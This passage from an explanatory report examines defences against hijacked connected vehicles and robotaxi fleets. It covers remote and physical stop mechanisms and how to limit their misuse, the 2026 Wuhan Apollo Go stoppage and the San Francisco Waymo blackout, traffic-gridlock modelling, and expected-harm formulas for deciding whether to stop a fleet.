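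Uptane protects updates and not ordinary commands, and it can't help if the manufacturer itself signs hostile software.

UN Regulations No. 155 and No. 156 also give the manufacturer the main responsibility, and neither requires a switch for the owner or an independent way to stop the vehicle. Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. Regulation No. 156 covers software updates, which must be "secure, authenticated, traceable and recoverable", according to a summary by Singapore's Ministry of Transport.

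Yutong says its European buses comply with both regulations. That is compatible with Ruter's finding, because the manufacturer can still use its own connection even if that connection is secure. EY considers the existing rules sufficient for electric buses, but the Norwegian ministry is less sure and is examining what further national measures European law would allow.

### A stop that only a person at the vehicle can clear

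A latched stop offers the most protection if someone has to release it at the vehicle with a physical key. The latch could be a relay held open mechanically, so that neither cutting the power nor restarting the car's computers would release it. An attacker who had taken over the company's entire network would still have to visit each car to get it moving again.

If a stopped vehicle can be restarted only with a key at the vehicle, a false stop would be expensive for a driverless fleet because the company would have to send someone to each vehicle. It would cost much less for vehicles with drivers. A dispatcher could phone or radio each bus driver, who would turn a key and continue.

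The release procedure also has to include a check of the vehicle's software. Otherwise a technician could release a car that still contains the attacker's program, and the car could drive away. If each check takes half an hour, a team of 100 would need 50 hours to clear 10,000 cars, not counting travel. The company could shorten this by having technicians install a clean copy of the software without examining the old one.

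### The danger of adding another target

Any device that lets defenders stop vehicles might let an attacker do the same. This objection is especially strong for buses, because if Norway responded to Ruter's test by fitting every bus with a radio stop receiver, it would give attackers a new way to do what Ruter fears.

A new stop mechanism is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent each year is greater than the harm expected from its misuse, or h × e × H > m × M. Here h is the yearly chance of a hijack, H is the harm the hijack would do, and e is the share of that harm the mechanism would prevent. Similarly, m is the yearly chance that someone misuses the mechanism, and M is the harm from that misuse.

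Suppose that h is 1%, H is 100 units and e is 60%. The mechanism then prevents an average of 0.6 units of harm a year. If m is 2% and M, the harm from misuse, is 50 units, the mechanism adds an average of 1 unit a year, and the company shouldn't install it. If limits on the mechanism reduce M to 5 units but also reduce e to 40%, it prevents 0.4 units a year and adds 0.1, so it is worth having.

These numbers are invented, but the formula shows why the type of vehicle matters. A driver can already brake a hijacked bus, so e is small, and M is large if the city depends on its buses. For an empty robotaxi, e could be much larger.

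The limits must be enforced inside the vehicles or the signing devices, where a hijacked server can't change them. A car's receiver can't detect how many other cars have stopped, so a company could limit the number by dividing 10,000 cars into 50 groups of 200 and giving each group its own key. A thief with one key could then stop at most 200 cars. But if the company kept all 50 keys in one safe, a thief who opened it could stop all 10,000 cars.

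An area limit works if each receiver compares its position with the area named in the message. Hostile software might falsify the position, so the receiver should have its own satellite antenna. Transmitters with a range of a few kilometers would add some protection, since someone who stole a key would also have to broadcast from nearby.

The receiver could release the car after two hours unless it got a new order. The company would then lose an afternoon to a forged stop instead of a week. The receiver would have to ignore further stops signed with the same keys that day, because otherwise the attacker could repeat the order.

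A stop that ends automatically after a time limit can't also stay latched until a person clears it. A company could use the latch when stopping a few cars and automatic release when stopping large groups.

| Size of the stop | Who must sign | How the stop ends |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 named cars | The company | A technician releases each car |
| All cars in one district | Any two of the company, the police and the regulator | After two hours, unless all three extend it |
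| The whole fleet | The police and the regulator, with offline keys | After two hours, unless both extend it with a second set of keys |

The limits work best when an attack is concentrated in one place. If 500 hijacked robotaxis are heading for a bridge, stopping every car within five kilometers gives the police two hours to block the road and disable the cars by hand. An attacker who forged the same order would disrupt one part of the city for two hours.

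These mechanisms work much less well when hijacked cars are causing damage in many cities. Defenders would then need the power to stop the whole fleet, which would also do the most harm if an attacker stole it. A company could make that power hard to steal by keeping the keys offline, but using it would then take longer.

If regulators required the same receiver in every make of car, a flaw in its software might let an attacker bypass the signatures and limits in all of them. Regulators could reduce this risk by setting common rules for what a receiver must do while requiring manufacturers to use several independently written designs. The Norwegian ministry similarly wants counties to buy buses from several suppliers.

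## The harm done by stopping many vehicles at once

A stop command that works perfectly can still do harm, because vehicles that stop in traffic block the road for everyone else. The Porsche, Delta and Intoxalock failures mostly kept parked cars from starting, but in March 2026 at least 100 driverless taxis stopped in moving traffic in Wuhan, China. Nobody is known to have ordered this, but a mass stop order could have a similar effect.

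### The evening of March 31 in Wuhan

The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars stopped without pulling over, some in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, as The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes.

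One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his taxi stopped. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that the app still showed his trip as active and that nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing so close. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The car could evidently still drive, so a quicker response might have got it out of the way much sooner.

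In a video cited by The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a traffic officer said that other passengers also hesitated to get out and called the police. One passenger who pressed the SOS button reached an agent within seconds and was told to leave the car. Another said that the system repeatedly hung up on him and that he had to call customer service more than 20 times.

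The police said that nobody was injured, but sources disagree on whether there were collisions. Wang mentions videos of rear-ended cars, while Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, says there were no accidents. A few minor collisions seem likely, given the videos.

### What stopped the cars

The police said the cause was a "system failure" and that the investigation was continuing. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the back-end system than suffered a fault in their driving software. A commentary on the Chinese portal iFeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact, without citing any investigation, that the lost connection triggered a "minimal risk" response, which made the cars stop where they were.

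A lost connection would be consistent with the automated message in Lu's car. But The Next Web reports that Apollo Go has more than 1,000 vehicles in Wuhan, and a lost connection alone doesn't explain why reports mention only about a tenth of them stopping. The others may have been parked or used a different server. No published account contains evidence of an attack.

On April 2 an official at the city's transport bureau promised to make the findings public. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its repairs by early September, and the findings appear not to have been published by November. Other companies therefore can't check whether their cars have the same weakness, and defenders can't tell whether cutting a similar fleet's connection would make the cars pull over or leave them in the middle lane.

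Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the day after the traffic jam. Later in April, Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators had stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles. According to the Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, which carries the Bloomberg report, companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities. Bloomberg did not name its sources, and Reuters could not immediately confirm the report.

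An industry-wide safety review ended in late June, and regulators gradually began issuing permits again, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By August 3, people could again book Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts, according to iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). One evening's stoppage had interrupted Baidu's service in its largest Chinese market for four months. Robotaxi companies may therefore hesitate to order a mass stop, even when they have good reason to suspect a hijack.

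On August 4 China published a mandatory safety standard for automated driving that takes effect in July 2027. It regulates when and how a car must perform a minimum-risk maneuver, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The iFeng commentary adds that the June draft required cars to cope with unstable communications without relying on remote help. If the final text keeps this requirement, fewer cars should stop in traffic when they lose contact. But a manufacturer might meet the requirement by letting the car finish its trip, which would make cutting service less useful against a hijacker.

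### Dead traffic lights in San Francisco

Dozens of Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco in December 2025 when a substation failure blacked out about a third of the city, including many traffic lights. The Next Web reports that Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they also began sending the company's remote staff requests for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the system couldn't keep up, and the waiting cars blocked streets.

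A rough calculation shows how long the wait in such a queue could be. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars. If 800 cars asked for help at once, and each of the roughly 70 assistants Waymo later reported having on duty took 30 seconds per request, the last car would wait almost six minutes. It might then reach another dead light a few blocks later and have to rejoin the queue.

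The stopped cars also got in the way of emergency vehicles. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, complained at a hearing in March 2026 that police and other responders were having to move robotaxis themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Waymo suspended its service during the power cut and later updated its software. In a hijack, the police would also have to look for cars that were still moving, and dealing with stopped cars would take them away from that search.

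### When stalled cars cut a city apart

The cars in Wuhan and San Francisco were too few to paralyze a city. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many stopped cars would paralyze Manhattan.

They first simulated a three-lane road. Each car sped up or slowed down according to standard equations for following the car in front, and changed lanes when this let it and its neighbors drive closer to their preferred speeds. After 100 seconds of simulated driving, the researchers stopped some cars at random and let the rest try to get past. The runs covered everything from no disabled cars to all of them, so the overall share in which traffic came to a complete halt, about 85%, means little by itself. Whether traffic halted depended mainly on the number of stalled cars per kilometer of lane, and hardly at all on how many other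 cars were on the road.

The reason is geometric. Two stalled cars in neighboring lanes block a two-lane road if their centers are less than about 14 meters apart, because a third car can't squeeze between them. For a road of length L with n stalled cars in each lane, the chance of at least one such blockage is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(n²), where q = (s/L)(2 − s/L) and s = 14 meters.

Here q is the chance that any one pair blocks the road, and n² is the number of pairs. On a one-kilometer, two-lane road with six stalled cars in each lane, q is about 2.8% and there are 36 pairs, so the chance of a blocked road is about 64%. At the same density, the full formula gives only about 15% for a three-lane road, because blocking it takes three stalled cars in a row. At 13 stalled cars per lane, that chance rises to about 82%. The formula closely matched the simulations and also worked when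 the researchers applied it to recorded positions of real cars.

Vivek and colleagues then marked each street on a map of Manhattan as open or blocked at random, using the probability for its length and number of lanes. At about 13 stalled cars per kilometer of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces, and drivers could move around within a piece but could no longer cross the city. Above 20 cars per kilometer, almost every street was blocked. Below about 10, nearly every intersection still had a route to a hospital or fire station, but access fell sharply once the network broke up.

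The critical density of 13 is about 10% of the cars that Manhattan's streets could hold bumper to bumper, or about 30% of the cars on the road in intermediate traffic. Each of the four largest carmakers accounted for around 10% of New York State's registered vehicles. The researchers estimate that disabling one maker's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up the network, and that disabling two makers' cars would have a more than 95% chance. A carmaker that ordered all its moving cars to stop immediately at rush hour would run roughly the same risk as in the one-maker case, if the command reached them all.

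Smaller numbers of disabled cars can still close off a neighborhood. With 2,500 across Manhattan, more than 95% of streets normally stayed open, but in one random run over 70% of the streets just south of Central Park were blocked.

These results come from a model that hasn't been tested against a real event, because no city has yet had so many cars disabled at once. The researchers placed the stalled cars at random, whereas a real fleet might cluster around stations or airports. They calculated the state of the streets immediately after the hack, before tow trucks could clear any cars, and assumed that drivers couldn't escape over a sidewalk. The model may therefore overstate how long a blockage lasts. It may also understate the disruption, because the Manhattan calculation counts only complete blockages. In Wuhan, about 100 cars in an operating area of 3,000 square kilometers were far too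 sparse to break up the road network, but they still caused jams by narrowing busy roads.

Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing connected cars among separate networks. With 20 networks that each served 5% of the cars, a hack of any one network would have less than a 10% chance of cutting parts of the city off from each other. Defenders could apply the same idea by stopping cars in small batches and checking the traffic before stopping the next batch.

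Defenders could also keep most of the stopped cars out of the traffic lanes. If 80% of a fleet pulled off the road, only a fifth would count toward the critical density, so they could stop five times as many cars before reaching it. This would be hard in Manhattan, where other cars often occupy the curb.

### Four ways to stop a moving car

How a car stops affects the people around it and how much longer the hijacker can use it. The distances below are for a car traveling at 50 km/h, assuming that an immediate stop brakes it at 3 meters per second squared and a gradual slowdown takes six times as long.

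| Way to stop | Time and distance | Harm to others | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | 5 seconds, 32 meters | Rear-end collisions, blocked lanes, passengers stuck in traffic | Very little |
| Gradual slowdown | 28 seconds, 193 meters | Fewer collisions, but blocked lanes unless someone steers the car aside | Steer the car while it slows down |
| Pull-over | About a minute, several hundred meters | Little if there is a free space, otherwise a blocked lane | Use the car until it finds a space, or prevent it from doing so by altering its software |
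| Block at the next start | Often hours | No collisions, but people stranded later | Drive the car until it switches off |

Suppose a hijacked car is 100 meters from a crowd. An immediate stop would halt it well short of the crowd. With the gradual slowdown, it would reach the crowd at about 35 km/h, fast enough to kill someone. A pull-over might not begin in time, and blocking the next start would not affect a car that is already moving.

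Most cars in a hijacked fleet won't be that close to a crowd. Immediately stopping a robotaxi on an elevated road could put its passenger in Lu's position, or worse if the next driver doesn't brake in time. A pull-over is usually better there if the defenders have a few minutes. A slowdown is safer for an ordinary car than for an empty one because the driver can steer to the shoulder. Defenders can therefore send different commands to different cars, for example an immediate stop to the few that are about to hit something, a pull-over to the other moving cars, and an ignition block to the parked ones.

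### When stopping the fleet is worth it

Defenders should stop a fleet when the harm they expect to prevent is greater than the harm of stopping it, or

p × e × H > C.

Here p is the probability that the hijack is real, and C is the harm done by the stop itself, which occurs whether or not the hijack is real. As in the formula for adding a stop mechanism, H is the harm of the hijack and e is the share of it that defenders would prevent. A stop is better than doing nothing when p is greater than C/(e × H).

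Suppose a company with 10,000 driverless cars on the road suspects that a hijacker controls 500 of them and plans to use them as weapons, but doesn't know which ones. All the numbers in this example are invented. The hijack would do 1,000 units of harm, and the company is considering stopping the whole fleet with one command.

| Command to all 10,000 cars | Share of harm prevented (e) | Harm of stopping (C) | Better than doing nothing if p is above | Best of the four if p is |
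|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block at the next start | 10% | 5 units | 5% | 5–11% |
| Pull-over | 60% | 60 units | 10% | 11–60% |
| Gradual slowdown | 70% | 120 units | 17% | 60–90% |
| Immediate stop | 90% | 300 units | 33% | Above 90% |

The last two columns differ because a command can be better than doing nothing but worse than a gentler command. If the company thinks there is a 40% chance that the hijack is real, an immediate stop prevents an expected 360 units of harm and causes 300, a net reduction of 60. A pull-over prevents an expected 240 units and causes 60, a net reduction of 180.

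The harm of stopping also depends on the time of day. At four in the morning, an immediate stop might do a tenth as much harm as at rush hour. In this example, C would fall to 30 units, and an immediate stop would be better than doing nothing at any probability above about 3%.

People may also disagree about what to include in C. A robotaxi company would probably count the loss of its operating permit, which matters little to pedestrians near a hijacked car, and would then wait for stronger evidence than the city would want. A police chief who doesn't have to tow the cars or compensate the passengers might leave those harms out and order a stop on too little evidence.

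### How false alarms change the answer

Alarms about rare events are usually false, even when the detector is very good. The automatic detector in the earlier example, which checks the fleet every minute, gives a false alarm about 0.53 times a year. If the chance of a hijack is 1% a year and the system detects 90% of hijacks, it gives a true alarm 0.009 times a year. About one alarm in 60 is real, so p is 1.7% after an alarm. That is too low to justify any of the four commands in the table.

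A second source of evidence can quickly change which command is best. If the police phone to report robotaxis driving off their routes, and such a call is 20 times as likely during a real hijack as during a false alarm, the probability of a hijack rises from 1.7% to about 25%, and a pull-over becomes the best command. The call has to be independent of the first alarm, because a second report based on the same data, such as another screen fed by the same server, adds almost no evidence.

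Waiting for more evidence can also be worthwhile. With a 25% chance that the hijack is real, ordering a pull-over at once has an expected net gain of 90 units. Suppose the company could find out for certain within two minutes, but a pull-over would then prevent only 50% of the harm instead of 60%. Waiting would have an expected net gain of 110 units, because the company would avoid a needless stop three times out of four. If a delayed pull-over would prevent only 40% of the harm, the gain from waiting would fall to 85 units, and the company should act immediately. There may be time for two minutes of checking if the cars are nine minutes from their target, but there isn't if they are already among pedestrians.

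### Not knowing which cars are hijacked

An attacker who wants to paralyze a city may need only a few cars if he can frighten the defenders into stopping the rest. Suppose the hijacker in the example controls 50 cars instead of 500 and could do 100 units of harm with them. Stopping the whole fleet immediately would prevent 90 units of harm but cause 300, so the attacker would have tripled the damage without taking over another car. Even a general pull-over would do as much harm as it prevented, 60 units.

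Knowing which cars to stop improves the result considerably. Suppose again that 500 of the 10,000 cars are hijacked, and that the company is now certain of it. Staff compare the cars' behavior and list 600 as suspicious, of which 450 really are hijacked. If the harm of stopping is the same for each car, immediately stopping the listed cars would prevent 810 units of harm and cause 18, a net benefit of 792. Immediately stopping all 10,000 cars would have a net benefit of only 600.

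The 50 hijacked cars missing from the list would still be driving. Pulling over the remaining 9,400 cars would prevent another 60 units of harm but cause about 56, which is hardly worthwhile. If the company thought it had missed 100 hijacked cars, pulling over all the remaining cars would clearly make sense.

In the model by Vivek and colleagues, a few stalled cars rarely block a road, but the risk of a blockage rises steeply as the density of stalled cars increases. Stopping 600 cars may therefore do much less than 6% of the harm of stopping 10,000. Assuming that every stopped car does equal harm probably understates the advantage of stopping only a short list of cars.

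An attacker who can falsify the cars' reported positions could make cars that weren't hijacked look suspicious, so that the company puts them on the list of cars to stop and leaves the hijacked ones off. Before ordering immediate stops, staff should check at least part of the list against street cameras or reports from police officers who can see the cars.
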